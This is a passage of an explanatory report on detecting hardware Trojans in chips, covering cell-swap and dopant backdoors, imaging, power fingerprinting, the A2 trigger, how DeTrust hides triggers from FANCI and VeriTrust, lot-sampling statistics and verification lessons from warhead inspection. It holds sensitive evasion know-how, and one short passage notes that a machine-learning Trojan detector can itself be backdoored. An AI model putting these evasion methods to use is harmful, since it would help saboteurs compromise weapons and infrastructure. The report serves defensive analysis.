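Most of these look-alikes are logical opposites. Four of the five pairs at 28 nm are an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth is XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they are the same. Replacing one of these cells with its opposite inverts the output at that point in the circuit. By the paper's count, about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip belong to these five pairs, so an attacker would have many possible targets.

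### Two swapped cells that unlock a processor

To demonstrate the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core that uses the RISC-V instruction set. Ibex normally checks whether a program has the privilege to perform an operation, such as reading protected memory. The researchers made this check always pass by swapping three cells in a 65 nm layout and two in a 28 nm layout, without having to move any wires between cells. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks on the firmware.

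The researchers didn't manufacture these chips, but the published pictures include nearly all the cells involved, so they could work out what an inspector would see. Their claim that the change is invisible is stronger at 28 nm than at 65 nm, where no pair of cells in the library matched perfectly.

This backdoor has no trigger and is always on, so a short test program that tried to read protected memory without permission would reveal it. Dorschel and colleagues did not build a version with a trigger, which they say would take far more swapped cells and more skill. It is therefore unclear whether someone could hide a complete triggered backdoor using only look-alike cells.

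The same method found all 24 changes in the original trial because the first team had chosen its swaps at random. Most pairs of cell types look quite different, with average scores between 0.35 and 0.5, so a random swap is usually visible. An attacker who had studied the library would swap only cell types that match perfectly. The inspector would then have to flag every cell of those types or none, so the method's sensitivity to these swaps would be close to zero.

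A sharper microscope would reduce the noise but could not separate two identical patterns. Photographing the lowest layer of wiring from the front might distinguish some pairs, but probably not XOR and XNOR at 90 nm, because their contacts are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in more advanced chips. That is plausible, but they had only one library at 28 nm and none for smaller process sizes.

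A designer can avoid the problem with almost no effect on the chip's size or performance. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs. The resulting Ibex core was 0.013% larger, with penalties of 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power. An attacker could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but an inspector could find it because it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to create libraries in which no two cell types share a via pattern. Neither measure helps someone who buys a chip that is already designed.

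### Changing the silicon instead of the wiring

A malicious foundry could also alter the silicon in a chip's cells without changing any cell's shape. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to control how silicon conducts. Some dopants produce n-type silicon, in which negative charges carry the current, and others produce p-type, in which positive charges do. A transistor works only if each of its regions is the right type.

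In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), an extension of their 2013 conference paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed a Trojan that changes the dopant type in a few transistors so that the affected gate always outputs 1, or always 0. They tested it on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make cryptographic keys, so an attacker has far fewer keys to try if some of the generator's bits never change. In a passage quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, they explain that the Trojan resists close optical inspection and comparison with a known clean chip because all the wiring layers still look legitimate.

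In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed on a purpose-built 180 nm chip that inspectors can see dopant types, contrary to an earlier assumption. They polished the chip down to its contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the silicon, and scanned it with an electron microscope.

Sugawara and colleagues used an effect called passive voltage contrast. At a suitable setting, the electron microscope's beam knocks out more electrons than it delivers, so the surface becomes positively charged. Electrons then flow in through the silicon to replace them, and the doping determines how easily they reach each contact. A contact they reach easily stays at a low voltage and looks bright, while a poorly supplied one charges up, pulls some of the escaping electrons back, and looks dark. The team could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and underlying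 silicon this way, though they could hardly see any difference with an ordinary optical microscope.

But telling all four combinations apart requires four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a small encryption circuit would take 77 pictures at the lower magnification, which would mean as many as 1,200 at the higher one.

The obstacle to detecting dopant Trojans is therefore cost. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* describes doping contrast across about 0.8 by 0.8 millimetres of a commercial Opteron processor, so the technique isn't confined to special test chips. Dorschel and colleagues think it could also distinguish some of their look-alike cells, but they expect uniformly good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to produce. Specialists are still working out the best settings.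 *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration*, a 2026 conference talk by Johnson, Arnold and colleagues from Zeiss and Infineon, reports that the contrast depends very strongly on the distance between the microscope and the sample.

### X-rays that leave the chip whole

X-rays can pass through a chip, so an inspector could in principle examine the same chip that will go into service. But according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, no available X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show structures as small as the chip's circuits. Researchers at the Swiss institute instead use ptychography. They aim a laser-like X-ray beam at many overlapping spots and record how each spot scatters it. A computer then works out what structure would produce all the scattering patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional model.

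In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team first used X-rays to image a cylinder ten micrometres wide, cut from an Intel processor that had cost about $50. A whole chip is too thick for X-rays to cross edge-on, so the team next built an instrument that tilts the chip and rotates it in the beam, and used it to image the wiring of an intact 16 nm chip. As a test, they put a small flaw in the design file for one wiring layer, and the mismatch with the scan was obvious.

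The main difficulty is speed. These are three scans made at the institute's Swiss Light Source:

| Resolution | Region scanned | Scan time | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | 0.3 mm square | 30 hours | intact chip |
| 19 nm | 40 micrometres wide | 60 hours | intact chip |
| 4 nm | under 5 micrometres wide | 40 hours | piece cut from a chip |

Scanning a chip of one square centimetre at the rate of the 19 nm scan would take more than 400 years. Levi and Aeppli agree that scanning a whole chip at the highest resolution is impractical, and they suggest zooming in on areas of interest. That works well for studying a known fault but is less useful for finding two cells that an attacker may have swapped anywhere on the chip.

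Levi and Aeppli expected brighter X-ray sources and better optics to one day increase the flow of X-rays 10,000-fold, which would cut the 400 years to two or three weeks. They also projected that a square centimetre could be scanned in under 30 hours at 250 nm resolution, which is too coarse to show the individual vias of a 28 nm cell.

Imaging has improved since then. The 4 nm scan, published in 2024, set a world record, and Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade of the Swiss source could in theory cut the scan time from 40 hours to one. In the United States, researchers at the upgraded Advanced Photon Source have imaged a chip at 50 nm resolution, according to Argyriou's *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* (2026). Argyriou sees an obvious use in checking that chips made overseas match their designs.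 The Swiss team was more cautious. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues wrote that high-resolution X-ray methods still lacked the throughput for large-scale inspection, and proposed speeding them up by using the regular layered structure of chips.

All of these scans require a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Laboratory instruments are much weaker. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of typical commercial instruments at 300 nm to 1 micrometre. Some experimental designs reach 100 to 150 nm, but they require more destructive sample preparation.

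Scanning a chip intact may still damage it. Levi and Aeppli mention that too much X-ray exposure can deform a chip, and Aidukas and colleagues are trying to lower the dose to limit radiation damage. A weapons programme would therefore need evidence that a scanned chip is still reliable before installing it. The published scans also mainly show metal wiring, which a dopant Trojan leaves unchanged.

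### The design file and the limits on the attacker

Both electron-microscope studies assume that the inspector has a Trojan-free design file, so they do not cover Trojans inserted during design.

The studies also restrict what the attacker may do afterwards. Puschner and colleagues considered added and swapped cells, while Dorschel and colleagues considered only swaps within the same library. Such an attack is realistic, since one person with access to the files could make the changes and the foundry would then manufacture the altered chip as usual. But the pictures show only the bottom of the chip, so they would miss a change confined to the wiring above. Dorschel and colleagues also exclude changes to doping and other manufacturing steps, and say that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything. Electrical measurements might catch some changes that pictures miss,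 but neither study tested this.

For a custom chip, the buyer should at least have the design file. The Air Force's equivalence check on custom weapon chips would have to catch both added and swapped cells. Puschner and colleagues had their best results with added cells, finding all 16, but at 95% confidence that result is also consistent with a method that misses one added cell in six. Swapped cells are harder to find, and the Air Force could photograph only a sample of the chips.

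Buyers of commercial chips rarely have the design file, because vendors treat it as a trade secret. They can photograph several chips and compare the images. This might reveal that someone tampered with one chip, but if the Trojan is in every chip the vendor sells, the images will match.

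## Can tests and measurements find a Trojan without destroying the chip?

Milling down a chip to photograph it destroys it, so buyers can't inspect chips this way if they want to install them. Instead, they can run a chip and check its outputs, measure its power use or timing, or search its design for suspicious logic before manufacture. Each method finds some Trojans, but researchers have built others that evade it.

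### Functional testing

In functional testing, a tester applies input patterns to a chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Manufacturers already do this to find defects. It works well against Trojans that are active all or most of the time, such as the two swapped cells that unlocked the Ibex processor. But it is almost useless against a rare trigger, because a single rig would need centuries to try every 64-bit value.

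A tester who happens to set off the trigger must also notice the payload. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) point out that most harmless software runs the same way whatever its privilege level. A chip could therefore give a test program full control of the system and still produce all the correct results.

### Chip fingerprints

Even a dormant Trojan usually draws a little current and slightly slows the wires it is attached to. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) proposed looking for these side effects. The idea came from code-breakers, who can work out a chip's secret key from its power consumption. The inspector measures the power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of a few chips from a batch, then takes those chips apart to confirm that they contain no Trojan. The measurements from these chips, including their normal noise,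 become the batch's fingerprint. The inspector then runs the remaining chips on the same inputs and rejects any whose measurements fall too far outside the fingerprint.

Agrawal and colleagues used simulations of power use, not manufactured chips, to detect Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They expected that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design the chips differently.

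Like any golden reference, the fingerprint can't expose a Trojan inserted at the design stage, because the fingerprint already includes the Trojan's power use.

### A trigger that stores charge

Nine years later, Yang and colleagues built A2, a Trojan about ten times smaller than the smallest that Agrawal's method could detect. It adds as little as one gate to a processor with about 100,000 gates.

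A2 counts events with a tiny capacitor instead of digital logic. Each time a nearby wire switches between 0 and 1, the capacitor takes some of the wire's charge. In ordinary use, the wire switches rarely and the charge leaks away. An attacker's program makes the wire switch rapidly, and after roughly ten switches the capacitor holds enough charge to change the bit that marks the running program as privileged. A digital counter designed to do the same job took 91 cells.

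Yang and colleagues had a processor containing the A2 Trojan manufactured, then tested ten of the chips at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. The attack worked on every chip, and none of the five ordinary programs they ran triggered it. Someone at the foundry could add A2 to an empty space in the finished layout, so searching the original design would not reveal it.

Power measurements from this processor show why such a small Trojan is hard to detect. The processor drew between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts on the ordinary programs, and the readings varied by up to 3 microwatts. In simulations, the higher-power version of the trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts. If 3 microwatts is the typical error of one reading, a single reading can't reveal the trigger. Averaging 10,000 independent readings would reduce the error to 0.03 microwatts, making the trigger clearly detectable by comparison with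 an otherwise identical clean chip.

But small variations in manufacturing make clean chips of the same design draw different amounts of power. If they differ by 1%, a 20-milliwatt chip with no Trojan might draw 200 microwatts more or less than average, which is 400 times the trigger's share. Taking more readings of each chip does not reduce this difference.

Timing is no easier to use. In simulations, the trigger delayed the wire it was attached to by about one picosecond, or 0.03% of a clock cycle. (Yang and colleagues give 0.33%, apparently a slip.)

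TeSR avoids the variation between chips by comparing the current a single chip draws at different times. It needs no clean reference, but Yang and colleagues note that the tests must first activate the Trojan. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that transmits a signal at the chip and measures the reflection. The reflection depends on the electrical impedance of the circuits, which a Trojan can alter without being triggered. However, a single extra gate would presumably alter it very little, and clean chips would still differ from one another.

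Yang and colleagues also doubted that a microscope would help, because the added gate looks much like its neighbours. That now seems too pessimistic if the inspector has the design file. Puschner and colleagues found all 16 of their simulated additions, which occupied the same kind of space A2 would, but their method destroys the chip.

### Screening chips by their power use

In January 2026, Thummala and colleagues proposed measuring the power use of every incoming chip as a quick check to pick out suspects for slower laboratory examination. They recorded a microcontroller's power use as it encrypted short messages, and trained a neural network on clean recordings only. The network could then flag unusual power use without having been trained on examples of tampering.

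The researchers tested only one chip in one session, despite the phrase "at scale" in the paper's title, and they altered the chip's firmware, not its silicon. They trained the network on 1,600 clean recordings and used another 400 to set the alarm level. They then tested it on 2,000 recordings of firmware with four malicious changes. With the alarm set so that 1% of the 400 clean recordings would trigger it, the network flagged 93.2% of the tampered recordings. With the alarm set at 5%, it flagged 97.1%.

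They also tested each change separately, with 1,000 recordings each:

| Change to the firmware | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation if the message starts with a certain byte | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after each encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One wrong bit in each encrypted message | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that returns a secret | 0% | 0% |

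The hidden command is the most like a real backdoor, and the network flagged none of its recordings because the test never sent the command. About 1% of those recordings should have been flagged by chance, so the zero may not be an actual measurement. Thummala and colleagues included the hidden command to show this limit, and they state that the method covers only code that the test runs.

Two of the other changes would be easy to find without measuring power. A functional test that compared the encrypted messages with the correct ones would reveal the wrong bit immediately, and a one-byte trigger appears in about one in 256 random messages. The delay better shows what power measurement can add, because the encrypted messages remain correct.

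The 93.2% is a share of recordings from one device, although Thummala and colleagues describe it as a share of tampered devices. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the network can distinguish tampering from the normal variation between chips, which is the main difficulty with fingerprinting. They acknowledge that they need to repeat it with more chips and sessions. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because they set it on those 400 clean recordings and didn't check it on new ones.

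The method's main advantage is speed. Recording 2,000 encryptions took minutes, far less time than a forensic examination. But with a 1% false-alarm rate, the buyer would send 100 chips from a clean shipment of 10,000 to the laboratory. The buyer would also have to retrain the network for each type of chip, and often after a change of firmware, compiler or supply voltage.

### Searching the design for nearly unused logic

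A company that licenses a circuit block from another firm often receives the block's design code or netlist, and can search it for Trojans before manufacturing anything. A Trojan has to stay hidden during testing, so part of its circuitry does almost nothing, and most search tools rely on this.

An early tool by Hicks and colleagues looked for pairs of signals that stayed equal throughout testing, which suggests that the circuitry between them is unused. Other researchers soon designed Trojans that avoided creating such pairs. Two stronger tools, FANCI and VeriTrust, followed in 2013.

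FANCI calculates a "control value" for each input of a piece of logic, which is the fraction of all possible input combinations in which flipping that input changes the output. In a circuit that checks for a 64-bit trigger, one bit changes the output only if the other 63 already match, so its control value is about 1 in 9 × 10^18. Most useful logic has far higher values. FANCI estimates these values from a sample of combinations, without running any tests, and flags signals whose inputs have unusually little influence.

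VeriTrust records which input combinations occur during functional tests and treats the circuit's output for all other combinations as unspecified. If the output can then be determined without a particular input, VeriTrust flags that input as a possible trigger.

*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 contest in which FANCI's developers let university teams try to hide backdoors from it in designs the teams chose. The defenders had about three days to run FANCI, plus roughly an hour of manual work per design. The defenders caught every stealthy backdoor, including one triggered by a 66-bit code.

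FANCI missed most of the frequently active backdoors, which it isn't designed to find. Ordinary testing should catch many of these, but two that FANCI missed depended on the reset signal and on the falling edge of the clock, which testers may neglect. Waksman and colleagues recommend using FANCI and functional tests together. The contest allowed only digital backdoors, so nobody could have entered something like A2.

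FANCI performed worst on a design that had a flip-flop between almost every pair of important gates. A flip-flop is a one-bit memory that holds a value until the next clock tick. FANCI usually analysed only the logic between flip-flops, so an attacker could hide a trigger by spreading it over several clock ticks.

### DeTrust

*DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) presented a general method for disguising Trojans that exploits this weakness. It also targeted VeriTrust, which Zhang had worked on.

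An attacker can get past FANCI by dividing the trigger into small pieces. For example, a 64-bit check can become sixteen four-bit checks, whose results pass through flip-flops to four more checks and then to a final one. Within each check, an input affects the output in 2 of 16 combinations, which gives it a control value of 0.125. That is far above the threshold of 0.001 that FANCI's developers suggested, but the full trigger is still just as rare.

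Zhang and colleagues hide a Trojan from VeriTrust in a different way, by mixing parts of the trigger with logic that the chip uses normally. Every input then affects some output during ordinary testing, so none appears redundant.

Zhang and colleagues put one disguised Trojan in each of five circuits. The detection tool FANCI missed all five at its suggested threshold. When they raised the threshold just enough to catch each Trojan, FANCI wrongly flagged between 31% and 44% of the signals. On the largest circuit, a processor with 143,172 gates, an engineer would have to check a very large number of harmless signals to find a Trojan of 184 gates.

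In a separate experiment, they disguised ten published Trojans and put them in the same processor design. After twelve functional tests, none had been triggered, and neither VeriTrust nor the earlier tool by Hicks and colleagues flagged any. When only a few tests had been run, VeriTrust did flag some of the Trojans, but it also flagged far more harmless logic.

Zhang and colleagues say that analysing several clock ticks together would expose the small control values again, but the work grows exponentially with the number of ticks, and many legitimate signals would look suspicious too. In the worst case, the analyst would have to check every state the circuit can reach. They suggest concentrating on the most sensitive parts of a chip, such as its encryption unit, and on whatever can influence them. A small controller for a weapon might be simple enough to analyse completely.

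### Machine learning and the Trust-Hub benchmark

Many newer detectors use machine learning instead of a fixed measure such as the control value. Some treat a netlist as a graph and learn to recognise abnormal structures in it. Developers often test Trojan detectors on Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojans contributed by researchers.

A high score on the Trust-Hub collection of Trojans is weak evidence of how well a detector would perform against a determined attacker. FANCI and VeriTrust both detected every Trust-Hub Trojan their developers tried, but even the much cruder method of flagging any code that the functional tests never execute catches many of them. VeriTrust also missed all seven of the Trust-Hub Trojans that Zhang and colleagues disguised, even though their triggers and payloads were unchanged.

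A machine-learning detector could fail in the same way if it has learned how the Trust-Hub contributors usually build Trojans. To find out, its developers would have to let people who know how it works design Trojans to evade it, as FANCI's developers did in 2013. A language model that reads design code might do better, since it could detect a circuit that has no purpose in the specification. But, as with the models that search binaries, an attacker could test Trojans against it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about FANCI, which an attacker can run without knowing what tests the buyer will use.

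The detector may also be compromised. Pan and Mishra designed a backdoor for the machine-learning model that looks for Trojans, which they describe in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*. A buyer who relies on a third party's model therefore has to trust the model as well as the chip.

### The disputed key in a military chip

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported finding a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an Actel chip that buyers configure after manufacture and that is sold in a military grade. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker could use the backdoor to extract the chip's entire configuration and to read or change sensitive information. The company replied that the hidden key was for failure analysis, or finding out why a chip has stopped working.

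Zhang and colleagues answer that an undocumented way into a system fits the dictionary definition of a backdoor. The key may therefore count as one, but the definition doesn't show why the company included it. An engineer who wanted a convenient way to diagnose faulty chips could have built the same circuit as a saboteur who wanted access to customers' systems. Measurements of the chip can't reveal why the circuit was built, though design records and internal correspondence might.

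The motive is crucial to a government deciding whether to accuse a supplier. It matters much less to a buyer deciding whether to put the chip in a weapon, because anyone who obtained the key could use it, whatever it was originally for.

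## How many chips must be destroyed to vouch for the rest?

A buyer who can't detect a small Trojan by measurement can still destroy some chips from a lot (a batch accepted or rejected as a whole) to examine them under a microscope, and install the others. How well this works depends mostly on how many chips the attacker altered. One good examination may be enough if every chip carries the same visible change, but if only one chip does, the buyer has to destroy nearly the whole lot to be reasonably sure of finding it.

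### The chance of missing every altered chip

Suppose a lot contains N chips, of which K are altered, and the buyer picks n at random and destroys them. Assume for now that the inspection never overlooks a change. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(N, n) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(N − K, n) of them contain only clean chips. The chance of missing every altered chip is therefore:

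C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

If one chip is altered, the buyer's chance of missing it is the share of the lot that the buyer doesn't destroy. A buyer who destroys 100 chips out of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. If ten chips are altered, the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

| Altered chips in a lot of 1,000 | Chance of missing all of them after destroying 100 | Chips to destroy for a 99% chance of finding one |
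|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 990 |
| 10 | 35% | 368 |
| 100 | about 1 in 68,000 | 43 |
| 1,000 | none | 1 |

In small lots, the number of altered chips matters more than their share. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, compare two lots in which 0.05% of the chips contain a Trojan. For a 99% chance of detection, the buyer would have to destroy about 9% of a lot of 100,000, which has 50 altered chips, but about 60% of a lot of 10,000, which has five. (Wu and colleagues give 8% and 58%, slightly less than the formula.)

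Removing a few chips from a very large lot hardly changes the proportion that are altered, so each chip in the sample is practically an independent draw. If 1% of the lot is altered, the chance that n sampled chips are all clean is 0.99 to the power n. Reducing that chance to one in a billion takes a sample of about 2,062 chips. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours of microscope time for one small 28 nm chip. At that rate, the sample would take a single microscope about eight and a half years.

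Even then, the result depends on the assumption that 1% of the chips were altered. If the attacker had altered one chip in 1,000, a sample of 2,062 would contain no altered chips about 13% of the time.

### The rule of three

A buyer rarely knows how many chips an attacker would alter, but can use a clean sample to put an upper limit on the altered share of the lot. The usual method is the rule of three. If n randomly chosen chips are all clean, then with 95% confidence the altered share of a large lot is below about 3/n. If a share p of the lot is altered, the chance that all n chips are clean is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

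So 300 clean chips put the bound at 1%, and 3,000 put it at 0.1%. The Walske criteria use a figure of one in a billion for accidental detonation in normal conditions. A bound that low would take about three billion clean chips, which is more than any weapons programme will ever buy.

The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the altered share is below 3/n, and it isn't the probability that a particular chip is altered. To calculate either probability, the buyer needs a prior, an estimate made before the inspection of how likely an attack was and how many chips it would have affected.

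Suppose a buyer destroys 100 chips from a lot of 1,000 and finds them all clean. Before the test, the buyer believed that an attacker had altered either ten chips in the lot or none. If the buyer had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, the chance that a given remaining chip is altered is now about 1 in 26,000. If the buyer had put it at 1 in 2, the chance is now about 1 in 350. A buyer who had instead considered every altered share from 0 to 100% equally likely would get about 1 in 100. The sample results are the same in all three cases, so the 95% upper bound on the altered share is also the same, at about 3%.

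A buyer can estimate the prior probability of manufacturing defects from the factory's record, but the prior probability of sabotage has to come from a judgement about the supplier and its enemies.

### When more samples don't help

Inspections can miss altered chips. If the misses are independent, the buyer can make up for them by examining more chips, though this is expensive. Suppose that 1% of a very large lot is altered and that an inspection has a 50% chance of catching each altered chip it examines. The buyer would then need to examine about 4,130 chips, instead of 2,062, to reduce the chance of catching no altered chips to one in a billion.

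Examining more chips doesn't help if the inspection misses the same change on every chip. Suppose an inspection always detects half of the changes an attacker might make and never detects the other half, so its average sensitivity is 50%. If an attacker has made one of these changes to every chip in the lot, the risk of missing it is 50% however many chips the buyer examines. A buyer who treats the misses as independent would wrongly calculate that examining 30 chips reduces the risk to less than one in a billion.

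Some of the Trojans described so far are like this, including swaps between cells with identical via patterns and changes in doping when the method shows only metal and shapes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes an example from electrical testing. Many chips can test themselves by running a set of patterns and compressing the results into a short signature, which they compare with the correct one. Different results can produce the same signature, so an attacker who knows the test can design a Trojan that leaves the signature unchanged, and every altered chip will pass.

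A buyer who has examined a few dozen chips with one method would therefore usually learn more about lot-wide changes by trying a different method than by destroying more chips. The second method helps only if it can detect changes that the first can't.

### Every chip or only a few

The number of chips affected depends largely on where the attacker works in the supply chain. A Trojan in the design code or the layout file normally ends up in every chip. Wu and colleagues expect malicious design software to affect every chip too, and say that destroying a few chips after manufacture would reveal its changes. This works only if the inspector has a clean reference.

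A foundry can put a Trojan in only a few of the chips in a batch, so destroying a few chips and finding them clean would not clear the rest. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a foundry that makes smart cards for bank logins and alters a few of them by using a separate mask, the stencil that prints the circuit. The foundry wouldn't have to keep track of the altered chips, because they could all activate by themselves later. Wu and colleagues add that a design software vendor working closely with a foundry could arrange for a limited number of chips to be altered.

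An attacker who alters fewer chips is harder to catch but can do less damage, so for nuclear weapons, sampling works better against some backdoors than others. To stop most of a country's missiles from launching, an attacker needs altered chips in most of the missiles. If half the chips in a large lot are altered, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. To arm a single bomb without authorization, the attacker might need only one altered chip, and a buyer who destroyed a random 10% of the lot for inspection would miss that chip 90% of the time.

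Finding the single chip would require examining every chip without damaging it, and no nondestructive method is yet both fast and sensitive enough.

### What lot-acceptance standards assume

The US military has sampled chips for decades, but mainly to control defects. According to a US Department of Defense guide, sampling relies on events recurring with some probability when a factory makes a series of lots in a stable environment. That assumption fits defects caused by a worn machine or a contaminated chemical, but not sabotage of a single lot or wafer.

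The current rules for military chips are in MIL-PRF-38535, published as DLA Land and Maritime's *Integrated Circuits (Microcircuits) Manufacturing, General Specification for* (2022). An appendix gives the number of chips to test for a 90% chance of rejecting a lot with a given share of defects. If no failures are allowed, the sample is 22 chips for a lot that is 10% defective, 231 for 1% and 2,303 for 0.1%. This is the same calculation as the rule of three, with 2.3 in place of 3 because the confidence is lower. For lots of 200 or fewer, a second table uses the exact formula. Its largest sample is 160 chips. If a buyer destroyed that many from a lot of 200, a single altered chip would still escape one time in five.

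Several rules that are sensible for defects would help a saboteur:

- Samples should be random, but in continuous production the manufacturer may instead take chips at regular intervals. Someone at the factory who knew the interval could alter only the chips in between.
- A manufacturer can choose a plan that permits failures. For 0.1% defective, it may accept a lot with one failure if it tests 3,891 chips.
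- After a failure, the manufacturer may enlarge the sample once. One radiation test calls for 22 chips from a lot with no failures, but if one fails, the manufacturer may test 16 more and accept the lot if they all pass.

Finding a Trojan in one chip out of 38 is proof that somebody has tampered with the lot, whereas one chip with poor radiation tolerance may be bad luck.

A separate standard for counterfeit parts, SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), is meant for parts that a buyer can't trace to the original manufacturer, such as those from a broker. According to a checklist for laboratory assessors, PJLA's *AS6171A Working Document* (2023), its sampling plan comes from the same military appendix but allows no failures. If the laboratory identifies a suspect part, it stops testing, and the customer decides whether to resume with a larger sample or the whole lot. That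 is a better rule for deliberate tampering, but most of the tests aren't meant to detect it.

The SAE AS6171 standard lists 69 signs of counterfeiting, such as traces of old markings and broken internal wires, according to a presentation by the chair of the committee responsible for it (Azarian 2022). Checking for these signs is a good way to catch a recycled chip sold as new, but a Trojan added at the original foundry need not leave any of them. When the buyer has no information about risk, the default is a set of tests for moderate risk, which aims for 65% confidence of detection.

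Azarian also said that the release current in September 2022 did not address tampered parts, though the committee planned to add them. It was working on netlist assurance, in which a laboratory recovers the netlist from a physical chip and searches it for hidden circuits. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), which measures how well a set of tests covers the known signs, also excludes tampered devices. A certificate under the 2022 release would therefore have provided very little evidence about backdoors, however large the sample.

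### Letting the inspector choose

Verifying nuclear disarmament poses a similar problem. A host country presents an object that it claims is a warhead. Inspectors from another country want to confirm this with a measuring instrument, but the host must keep the warhead's design secret. Many proposals therefore use an information barrier, a device that processes the measurements internally and displays only whether the object passed. A backdoor in this device could harm either side, by leaking the design to the inspectors or by letting a fake warhead pass.

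*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes an information barrier the two countries developed using ordinary commercial electronic components. The device checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. In the countries' 2010 exercise, the host supplied and operated the equipment to protect its security, but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to UK government slides (2012).

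*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a version of random selection in more detail. The host makes a set of neutron detectors and records each one's efficiency. The inspector then chooses some for the inspection and can take the others home to check the host's figures. The host must make the detectors before it knows which ones the inspector will use, so any it has tampered with may end up in the inspector's laboratory.

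Suppose an inspector picks one of 20 detectors at random to use and tests the other 19. If the tests always reveal tampering, a host that has altered one detector has a 1 in 20 chance of not being caught, and a host that has altered two will certainly be caught.

This is much better than ordinary lot sampling because the inspector examines nearly everything and uses very few of the items. A chip buyer could do the same, but it would be expensive. If the buyer purchased 1,000 chips, installed ten and destroyed the rest inspecting them, a single altered chip would have a 1% chance of being installed. Lowering that chance to one in a million would mean buying a million chips for each one installed, and the buyer would be no safer from a change that the inspection couldn't detect.

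Inspectors may also choose the reference warhead. In template verification, they compare each candidate with a warhead they already accept as genuine, which *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) calls a "golden copy". *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a random launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. To defeat this, the host would have to keep fake warheads on missiles it relies on for defence. Chip buyers have no equally convincing source for a golden reference, since a foundry loses little by putting a Trojan in chips it has no other use for.

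### Substitution after selection

Random selection is worthless if someone can swap the chosen item afterwards. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) therefore proposes that both countries take joint custody of a warhead as soon as the inspectors pick it. The host country later dismantles it out of the inspectors' sight, but in an area that nothing can enter or leave.

Measuring equipment needs the same protection. Under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear forces, inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days ahead. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that the host could then partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and that the host stored it between uses. These rules protected the host from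 spying but gave it opportunities to alter or replace the equipment. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), common countermeasures are tamper-indicating seals, surveillance of the equipment, authentication of its data, and tests with calibration materials.

Seals are useful only if inspectors can judge how well they work. In the 2010 British-Norwegian exercise, the host wouldn't discuss how its containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't assess the seals' weaknesses. They also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement.

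A larger exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011 led to a dispute over who was in charge of checking the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* summarises a review of the exercise by two Los Alamos scientists. The inspecting side reportedly hadn't expected to justify its checks, while the host expected an equal say in them. An inspector who has to explain each check in advance loses some of the benefit of surprise. A 2017 report by the US National Nuclear Security Administration on the two countries' first 15 years of joint work still listed custody and data authentication among the remaining gaps.

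A chip buyer who relies on sampling should take similar precautions. The buyer should choose the sample, and only after the whole lot has arrived, because a supplier that picks the chips for the laboratory can send clean ones. The remaining chips have to stay under guard until someone installs them. Otherwise, a shipper or warehouse worker could replace a few, and the laboratory's results would no longer apply to the whole lot.

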